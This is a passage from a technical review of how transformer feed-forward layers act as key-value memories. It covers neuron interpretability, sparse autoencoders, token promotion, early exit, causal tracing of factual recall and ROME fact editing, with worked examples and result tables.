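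In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the strongest examples can be misleading. They ranked sentences by the value of a single entry in BERT's final hidden state. For entry 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events, and those from a collection of novels had no obvious connection to either topic. On average, each entry showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

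They also had annotators look for patterns in the top ten sentences for random directions in the hidden state. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for single entries and 14% for sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for almost any direction have something in common. Geva and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and all their prefixes came from Wikipedia. Their finding that every key had a pattern therefore doesn't show that the keys are special directions.

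Individual keys may be easier to interpret than the hidden-state entries Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, because a feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each memory coefficient separately. Rotating the list of coefficients would change the results, and this favors aligning useful features with single neurons during training. The hidden state has no such step, and its entries are largely interchangeable with other directions.

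The token detectors in OPT provide stronger evidence because Voita and colleagues recorded whether each neuron was active at all across more than 5 million tokens, instead of relying on the strongest examples. To count as a detector, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. Larger models had more detectors, and the 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351. These neurons support the finding that low layers respond to particular words, but they make up well under 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

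Voita and colleagues found that in some layers in the lower half of the largest model they studied, over 70% of neurons were never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens, although these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear there. Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it was. Voita and colleagues argued that these neurons don't fit the key-value account of Geva and colleagues, even though the same formula describes their computation. In that account, keys respond to patterns in the text and values favour likely next words.

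A more basic difficulty is that a key's input is a hidden state, not text, so the text pattern only indirectly describes what the key responds to. *MemoryLLM* (2026) avoids this with a new architecture that cuts the feed-forward layers off from the residual stream. Their input comes from a finite set indexed by token, so researchers can examine a layer's response to each one. We can learn little about existing models from this design, because their feed-forward layers depend on context.

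### Gated layers in newer models

The gated feed-forward layers in most current models give each neuron a second input vector, $g_i$, and the memory coefficient becomes

$$m_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can add its value in one context and subtract it in another. A list of the value's top tokens therefore describes only half of what the neuron can do.

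Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what such neurons read with what they write in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. This comparison uses only the weights of one layer, without example texts or the unembedding, so it avoids both main weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

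In all 12 models, the typical similarity between $k_i$ and $v_i$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. A neuron with positive similarity tends to strengthen a direction it reads from the hidden state, and one with negative similarity tends to weaken it. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote close to a direction they read, and the share reached 50% in the early-middle layers. More than 80% of these neurons strengthened the direction $k_i$, but only when a different direction, $g_i$, was also present.

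The directions these neurons read and write were rarely identical, so the neurons probably add something related to what they read. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They suggest that the early-middle layers build up information about the concepts in a text, while the last layers remove information that doesn't help predict the next token. They haven't yet tested this by removing the neurons. A neuron's weights can also be a poor guide to its effect in a particular context. Based on its weights, one late neuron in OLMo 7B should weaken "again", but it strengthened "again" in some contexts where that was a plausible next word.

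Older models without gating are arranged differently. In GPT-2, neurons that weaken the direction they read are mostly in the earlier layers, and in OPT, the token detectors that suppress the tokens that activate them are in the lower half. So the depth at which neurons remove information seems to depend on the architecture, and Geva and colleagues' boundary at layer 10 of 16 may not apply to gated models either.

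### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons are harder to describe than the token detectors because they tend to be active in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, 2025). One possible reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately on a model's internal vectors. It turns a vector $h$ into a longer list of features and then rebuilds the vector from them:

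$$\hat{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises the use of many features at once. Each vector should then be a sum of a few features, which researchers hope will each have a single meaning. The formula has the same form as that of a feed-forward layer, with $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ acting as the keys and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ as the values. Unlike the feed-forward layer, the autoencoder is not part of the model and only approximates one of the model's vectors.

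*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, found that autoencoder features were easier to interpret than neurons. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted the activity of each on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. A manual check of 50 of each gave the same result, and the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

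Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller difference. They evaluated all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They treated each memory coefficient as a feature and each value as its direction. In a second version, they kept only the ten strongest neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. They also tested feed-forward layers with random weights. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

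| Measure | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from a written description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few features | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over extra features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Separation of two correlated concepts, such as gender and profession | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
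| Share of variation in the layer's output that the features reproduce | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Neurons were slightly better than the autoencoder at keeping a simple concept in one place, and they reproduce the layer's output perfectly because they are the layer's own units. The autoencoder was better at separating correlated concepts, but Ye and colleagues found that this score changed a lot with the number of features removed. They concluded that autoencoders offer only a limited advantage.

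The first row looks less favourable to neurons when compared with the random layer, which scored 0.679 without having learned anything. The autoencoder scored 0.103 higher than the random layer, and the full set of neurons only 0.031 higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding margins were 0.161 and 0.095. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closed most of the gap between neurons and the autoencoder in both models, which suggests that a neuron's weak activations are the hardest to describe. But those ten neurons reproduced only 16% of the variation in Gemma's layer output and 24% in Llama's. The error ranges on the description scores, about ±0.25, are also wider than any of these differences.

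One of the researchers then rated 50 random features from each source without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each one most. The rater found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern for every key, but they required only three similar prefixes out of 25. Most neurons and most autoencoder features fail a standard closer to "this neuron has one meaning".

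The two methods can find different things even when their scores are similar. Ye and colleagues compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In one Gemma layer, only 527 of 9,216 neurons closely matched a transcoder feature, and 41% had no similar feature. The transcoder may have split neurons that mix several patterns into simpler parts, or it may have found patterns that the layer doesn't use. The second possibility is serious because earlier work had shown that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from a randomly initialised model.

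### Single neurons as causes

A neuron that is hard to describe can still be a useful unit if changing it has a predictable effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron's influence on the choice between the singular and plural verb, then kept the most influential neurons and set every other neuron to its average activation.

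Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those 200 removed almost all of it. They needed a similar number of sparse autoencoder features, but about 100 times as many entries when they used the feed-forward output vector instead of the neurons' memory coefficients. This fits the argument that the nonlinear function gives single neurons a special status that the entries of the output vector lack.

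The chat version of the model was also asked questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron's description, written by another language model, referred to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing that neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of 50 questions. Changing a group of neurons whose descriptions were about the concept of a state left the top answer unchanged.

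These results support using neurons as units for testing causes, at least on short and simple prompts, but give less support to the idea that each neuron stores one readable memory. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They list circuit size as a limitation because so many neurons are hard to interpret without grouping them first.

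## How do feed-forward layers add up to a next-word prediction?

A feed-forward layer's output usually depends on many neurons. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activates 10% to 50% of each layer's 4,096 keys, so each layer adds up roughly 400 to 2,000 weighted values. The number of active keys drops towards layer 10, around the depth where semantic patterns begin to outnumber shallow ones.

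To see how these values combine, the researchers unembedded each layer's whole output on 4,000 random prefixes from held-out text. They then compared the output's top token with the top token of every value in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases. This can happen because a token can have the highest total score without ranking first in any single value. Suppose one value gives "cricket" a score of 3 and "baseball" a score of 2, while another gives "pitcher" 3 and "baseball" 2, and all other scores are zero. Their sum gives "baseball" 4 and the other two words 3 each.

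The comparison included inactive values, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Among the cases where the output matched at least one value, 60% had a common word such as "the" or "of" as the target token, and 43% had a prefix of fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single values may store a few very common continuations, so predicting these doesn't require combining values.

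### Small revisions to a running prediction

Each feed-forward layer adds its output to a residual stream in which some token already has the highest probability. In roughly a third of cases, the stream's top token in the bottom few layers matched the model's final prediction. That share rose quickly from layer 10 onwards, as did the probability of the predicted token.

In the vast majority of cases, adding the feed-forward output left the stream's top token unchanged, even though the output on its own usually favoured a different one. When the top token did change, it rarely became the feed-forward output's favourite. More often a third token took first place. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer vetoes the leading token and lets another candidate move up. But a push in favour of the new token could have the same result, as these invented scores show:

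| Token | Residual stream | Output that vetoes "people" | Sum | Output that promotes "same" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| same | 4.5 | 0.0 | **4.5** | 1.0 | **5.5** |
| other | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In both versions, the stream favours "people", the feed-forward output favours "other", and the sum favours "same".

Some of these late revisions are large. Geva and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the last feed-forward layer produced such a compromise. In 66 of them, the new word was distant in meaning from the old one ("people" became "same", for example), and in the other 34 it was related ("gastric" became "stomach").

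### What one value does to the probabilities

To separate promotion from veto, researchers need to measure what each value does to each token's score. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated every weighted value $m_i v_i$ as a separate update to the whole vocabulary. Let $h$ be the residual stream before the update and $u_t$ the column of the unembedding for token $t$. Leaving out the final normalisation, the token's logit is $h \cdot u_t$, and the softmax starts by exponentiating it. After the update, this unnormalised probability becomes

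$$e^{(h + m_i v_i)\cdot u_t} = e^{h \cdot u_t} \times e^{m_i (v_i \cdot u_t)}$$

The update therefore multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by $e^{m_i (v_i \cdot u_t)}$. The dot product $v_i \cdot u_t$ depends only on the model's weights, while the memory coefficient $m_i$ depends on the text and is the same for every token.

In the toy vocabulary used earlier, the hidden state (1, 2) gives "the", "football" and "baseball" logits of 1, 2 and −1. Adding the value (−1.5, 0.25) with a coefficient of 2 has this effect:

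| Token | Probability before | Score from the update | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 25.9% | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| football | 70.5% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 61.8% |
| baseball | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.1 | 37.5% |

"Football" becomes less likely despite its positive score. The softmax divides by the new total, which is 1.88 times the old one, so a token's probability rises only if its multiplier is above 1.88. Geva and colleagues describe any positive score as an increase in probability, which holds for the unnormalised probability but not always for the final one.

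GPT-2's final normalisation is a further complication. Each value's top 30 tokens with and without normalising the value first overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap between real values and random vectors.

### Concepts in the values

Graduate students then looked for concepts that covered at least four of each value's top 30 tokens. They examined 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom".

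The annotators matched 55.1% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model to a concept, and 37% of those in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, they matched 22.7% and 16%. None of the random matches in the Wikipedia model were semantic or grammatical, so they were all lists of names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

These concepts appeared at every depth, including layers 1 to 10, where the values' top tokens had almost never matched the next token.

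The annotators found fewer concepts in whole feed-forward outputs. Once Geva and colleagues excluded groups of punctuation and common words, concepts covered only 19.7% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. This fits the earlier finding that a layer's output differs from its parts. The comparison also makes the single-value result more convincing, because each output is a mixture of real values and therefore a stricter baseline than random vectors.

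### Promotion or elimination?

To test how values change the leading token, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 examples through the Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2. They looked at two kinds of event. In one, a feed-forward layer moved the model's final choice into first place, where it stayed. In the other, a feed-forward layer knocked the leading token out of first place. For each event, they took the ten strongest updates in the layer, measured by the coefficient's size times the value's length, and recorded the scores these gave to the token in question:

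| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | Token takes first place for good | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model | Token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 | Token takes first place for good | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A score of 8.5 multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by about 4,900. Tokens that rose to first place had high scores, as expected. Tokens that fell had mean scores close to zero, which is more informative because those scores should be clearly negative if the layers worked by veto. Geva and colleagues concluded that a leading token usually loses its place because the layer promotes other tokens past it.

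The evidence for this has two gaps. First, the ten strongest updates typically account for only about 5% of the total strength of a layer's updates, so the remaining 4,086 values could still combine to lower a token's logit. An average score of −0.001 from each would lower it by about 4. Second, the zero point of the scores is partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every column of the unembedding changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make a positive score negative. The difference between the two kinds of event is therefore better evidence than the sign of any one score.

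The last few layers also behave differently. In layers 14 to 16 of the Wikipedia model and 23 to 24 of GPT-2, some strong updates sharply lower the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to less than 2% of the values. Some of these values are in the upper layers and promote very rare words, while others occur at all depths and promote very common ones. Both kinds were active mainly after prefixes of up to three tokens or where the next token was obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

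### Turning up chosen values

If values promote concepts, raising a value's coefficient should make the model write more about its concept. Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They spent less than five minutes searching for ten values whose top tokens included words like "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", and fixed their coefficients at 3 throughout generation. An automatic scorer then rated continuations of 20 tokens:

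| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten values chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten values chosen by toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | not given |

Self-debiasing is an earlier method that lowers the probability of words the model favours when its prompt invites toxic text. The hand-picked values cut toxicity by 47%, more than any other method, but also raised perplexity the most.

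The third row is a rough control. Geva and colleagues drew its ten values at random from those whose top tokens the scorer rated as harmless, and these values reduced toxicity by only 10%. So the effect depended on which tokens the values made more likely, not just on disturbing the model. This is causal evidence that a value's top tokens can predict how it changes the text, although only for ten values that the researchers chose because their meaning was clear.

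### Do gated layers work the same way?

Few researchers have tested these claims on models with gated feed-forward layers. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication of the composition counts or of the comparison between promotion and elimination.

The same algebra applies to gated layers, because their output is still a weighted sum of values, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) sets out. A negative coefficient inverts the multiplier, so a value that triples a token's unnormalised probability at a coefficient of 1 cuts it to a third at −1. In one late-layer OLMo 7B neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined, a negative coefficient promotes "when" and a positive one suppresses it. Because the same value can do both, it's impossible to tell from a gated model's weights alone whether promotion or elimination is more common.

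The closest recent test of the concept finding is *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. To separate the concepts that a neuron mixes, the method looks for directions close to the neuron's value that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. After finding one, it masks those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times per value. The researchers call each direction a vocabulary channel.

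To test whether the channels are separate, they removed one channel from a value, then inserted the resulting vector into a prompt that gets the model to put the vector into words. The removed channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel from the same value made those tokens appear 14% to 24% more often on average, though the effect varied widely between cases.

This supports the view that values in gated layers hold readable concepts, and suggests that one value may hold many more concepts than the one or two that annotators found in older models. However, the test decodes each value in isolation, so it doesn't show how much any channel contributes when the layer adds thousands of values to a prediction on ordinary text. Avrahamy and colleagues also chose the four layers they tested because these line up well with the vocabulary.

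### Saturation and early exit

A token's prediction saturates at the first layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. For example, if the logit lens gives "cat", "dog", "dog", "dog" after the four layers of a small model, the prediction saturates at layer 2. An early "dog" would not count if "cow" later replaced it, even if "dog" came back at the end.

Geva and colleagues measured saturation on 10,000 examples. In the 16-layer Wikipedia model, 35% of examples had saturated by halfway through the layers, and 15% needed every layer. In the 24-layer GPT-2, only 12% had saturated by halfway, and 34% needed every layer. The method applies the unembedding directly to hidden states, so it could place saturation too late in a model whose middle layers use a different basis.

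Stopping at saturation would save computation without changing the top token, but saturation can't be confirmed until the later layers have run. Geva and colleagues tried to predict it from the feed-forward updates. They sorted the Wikipedia model's value vectors into 200 groups by similarity. For 9,000 examples with known saturation layers, they recorded which groups supplied the ten strongest updates at each layer. Their rule compares a new example's active groups at the current layer with those of examples that saturated there and examples that saturated later. It stops the computation when both the average and the maximum overlap are larger for the examples that saturated there.

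| Signal used to stop | Same top token as the full model | Layers saved (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of the ten strongest updates | 94.1% | 3.2 |
| Classifier on the hidden state | 94.4% | 3.0 |
| Classifier on the whole feed-forward output | 92.9% | 3.1 |

The rule saved 20% of the layers, counting only examples where the prediction stayed the same. The saturation figures imply that a perfect rule would save about 6.1 layers, or 38%, so this one achieved about half of the possible saving. Geva and colleagues tested their rule on the Wikipedia model because even a perfect rule would save only about 18% of the layers in the 24-layer GPT-2.

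The result connects the feed-forward findings to early exit, because the values a layer activates partly indicate whether the layers above will change the prediction. But these values add no information beyond the hidden state, from which the layer computes its coefficients, and a simple classifier on the hidden state did about as well. The test also covered only single predictions, not the generation of a text, where each early stop leaves gaps in the key-value cache. The search for work on gated models found no replication of this rule.

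### What happens after the top token settles

After the top token saturates, later layers still change the rest of the ranking. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of saturation to lower ranks, so that the second rank saturates once the token in second place stops changing. They ran news articles through the 48-layer GPT-2 and kept the positions where the top token had saturated by 85% of the model's depth. On average, the top five ranks saturated in order, from first to fifth.

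The tendency is weaker than the study's subtitle, *Transformers Determine Top Tokens In Order*, suggests. Lioubashevski and colleagues measured it with a strict version of Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order and counts ties as wrong. The average was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in the right order. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the saturation layers produced a value as high, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

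They also found the order in an image classifier, a speech recogniser and, more weakly, a GPT-2 with random weights. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so the architecture must produce part of the effect. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model treats settling each rank as a separate task and does these tasks in sequence. As evidence, a linear classifier identified the current task from a hidden state in the trained GPT-2 with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

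The spacing of the scores could be a simpler explanation. In a large vocabulary, the gap between the top two scores tends to be the widest, and the gaps keep shrinking further down the ranking. Small changes in late layers would then reorder the lower ranks more often, even if the model doesn't switch between tasks.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They took two positions with the same final top token, one of which saturated much earlier, and copied a hidden state from the earlier-saturating position into the next layer at the other. The second position often saturated immediately if the copied state came from the saturation layer or above, and almost never did if it came from below. But states from the saturation layer or above already ranked the shared token first, probably by a margin that later layers would not overturn. Copying them transferred that lead along with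 any signal to switch tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the second position to saturate.

Whatever its cause, the order affects what early exit preserves. Stopping at saturation keeps the top token, which is enough for a program that always picks the most probable one. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities also depends on the lower ranks, which may still be changing. When GPT-2's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if that token had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. The early-settling cases may have been easier, so this doesn't show that extra layers after saturation improved the second-ranked token.

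## At what depth do feed-forward layers supply facts?

Nothing in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" tells a model that the next word is "Seattle". The model has to get this fact from its parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out at which layers and positions this happens. The method is a form of activation patching, and it compares three runs of the same prompt:

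1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers store every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The noise is large enough that the model usually can't tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace one hidden state, such as the one at "le" after layer 10, with its clean version. The layers above then run as usual.

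Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this prompt in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

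For example, if restoring one state raised the probability to 50%, its indirect effect would be 49.9 percentage points, or 54% of the probability the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the model carries the information it needs.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring a single hidden state at the last subject token ("le" in the example) recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. The effect peaked at layer 16 (layer 15 in their count from zero). States near the top of the stack at the last position also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts from that position. The peak at the last subject token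 was a new finding. In a decoder-only model, this is the first position that can draw on the subject's whole name.

### Which sublayer restores the answer?

To find out which of the earlier sublayers supplied the fact, Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring one output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, with the window centred near layer 18, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Ten layers make up a fifth of the model, so this result identifies a region rather than a particular layer.

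In another test of the middle layers' role, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token but held the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the subject, but the model needs the middle feed-forward layers to turn it into information that helps predict "Seattle". Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

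Some prompts don't follow the average pattern. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". The model may have guessed the place from the French title without recalling anything about her, so a correct answer doesn't always mean that the model has stored the fact.

### Three steps from subject to answer

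Causal tracing locates information that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how that information reaches the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and about 1,200 facts for each model. They describe recall in three steps. Feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, information about the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the last position, and attention then selects the attribute that fits the relation.

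The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from blocking attention. Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero after the softmax. They blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, since information blocked at only one layer could still get through at the next.

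When the last position couldn't attend to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking this attention in the upper-middle layers caused the largest falls. When the last position couldn't attend to the other tokens, which express the relation, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were lower. The critical layers for the relation were still lower than those for the subject when the prompt put the relation first.

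To study the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the top 50 tokens at each layer. They calculated what share of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The average of the subject's token embeddings gave a rate of only 4.1%, so the model must have added most of these associations in its layers.

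Geva and colleagues then set ten consecutive feed-forward outputs at this position to zero. Doing this in the early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This places much of the enrichment in earlier layers than the peak Meng and colleagues found. However, removing ten feed-forward outputs could disturb the hidden state so much that the logit lens no longer gives any sensible words, whether or not the missing layers held facts about the subject.

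For the last step, Geva and colleagues unembedded each attention output at the last position. At least one of these outputs had the model's final answer as its top token in 68.2% of queries, compared with only 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The matches occurred in the upper layers, at about the depth where blocking attention to the subject harmed predictions most.

At these layers, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does more than copy that state's top-ranked word. The result depends on both the subject position and the last position. When the last position couldn't attend to the subject, attention outputs matched the answer in only 30.2% of queries.

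All these tests used short prompts and looked only at the first token of each answer. For "Washington", this could be just "Wash".

### Tracing newer models

The same general pattern appears in several newer models, though attention in the early layers seems more important in some of them. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. The DeepSeek models were small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model.

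In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. The DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama, so the difference seems to come from the original model rather than from DeepSeek's training.

Choe and colleagues also restored clean hidden states while holding one type of sublayer to its corrupted output, in the layers where that type had the most concentrated effect. This reduced the indirect effect by the following amounts:

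| Model | Attention held | Feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen. But when Choe and colleagues set early attention outputs to zero in a third test, the Qwen models predicted far fewer words related to the subject. The researchers concluded that these models store many facts in early attention layers, and that the test in the table does not detect this because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

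But early attention may just be combining the tokens of the subject's name. At "le", the model needs information from "Space" and "Need" before its feed-forward layers can supply any facts about the Space Needle. Restoring clean attention outputs would then bring back the answer, and removing them would leave the feed-forward layers with too little of the name to identify the subject. Holding attention to its corrupted output would matter much less once the hidden state contained the whole name. This explanation fits all three results even if attention doesn't store the facts.

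*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence of where a different type of model recalls facts. It traced LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On the study's recovery measure, restoring attention in the first layer scored 0.238, restoring the next eight feed-forward layers scored 0.781, and restoring both scored 0.943. No single feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.03, so the model seems to spread recall over several layers, as GPT-2 XL does.

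LLaDA-8B had a second feed-forward peak at layers 19 to 26, counting from one. The study attributes this peak to the model passing on information it has already retrieved, not to a second lookup. In causal tracing generally, a peak may not mark where a model retrieves a fact, because restoring information anywhere along its route can bring back the answer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a simpler pattern in the four models it traced. Feed-forward layers mattered most at the last subject token in the lower and middle layers, and attention mattered most at the answer position in the upper layers. Tokens in a masked diffusion model can attend in both directions, so every subject token can draw on the whole name. The one-way attention in models like GPT therefore can't be the only reason the last subject token matters.

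### Can editing show where a fact is stored?

If a layer stores a fact, changing the right part of that layer should change the model's recall of the fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to single neurons. It looked for the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the model's expression of a fact in fill-in-the-blank prompts. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" weakened that expression, and amplifying them strengthened it.

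Meng and colleagues instead changed how a whole group of neurons works together. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one fact by changing the values in one feed-forward layer. To make GPT-2 place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first averages the layer's memory coefficients at the last subject token over several texts that end with "The Space Needle". These coefficients, $m_*$, normally produce the output $m_*V$, where $V$ is the matrix of values. ROME then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" while having little effect on how it continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the values so that $m_*$ produces $v_*$:

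$$\hat{V} = V + \frac{C^{-1}m_*^\top\,(v_* - m_*V)}{m_*C^{-1}m_*^\top}$$

The matrix $C$ records which coefficients tend to be active together in ordinary text. It is used to limit how much the change affects the layer's response to common combinations, so the layer's output for other inputs stays nearly the same.

In the two-neuron layer from the earlier example, coefficients (2, 1) and values (−1, 0) and (0, 1) give the output (−2, 1), which favours "baseball". To get the output (0, 3), which favours "football", ROME would change the values to (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 1.4), taking $C$ as the identity matrix. Both values change, so the new association is spread across both neurons.

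Meng and colleagues tested such edits on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer beats the true one | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

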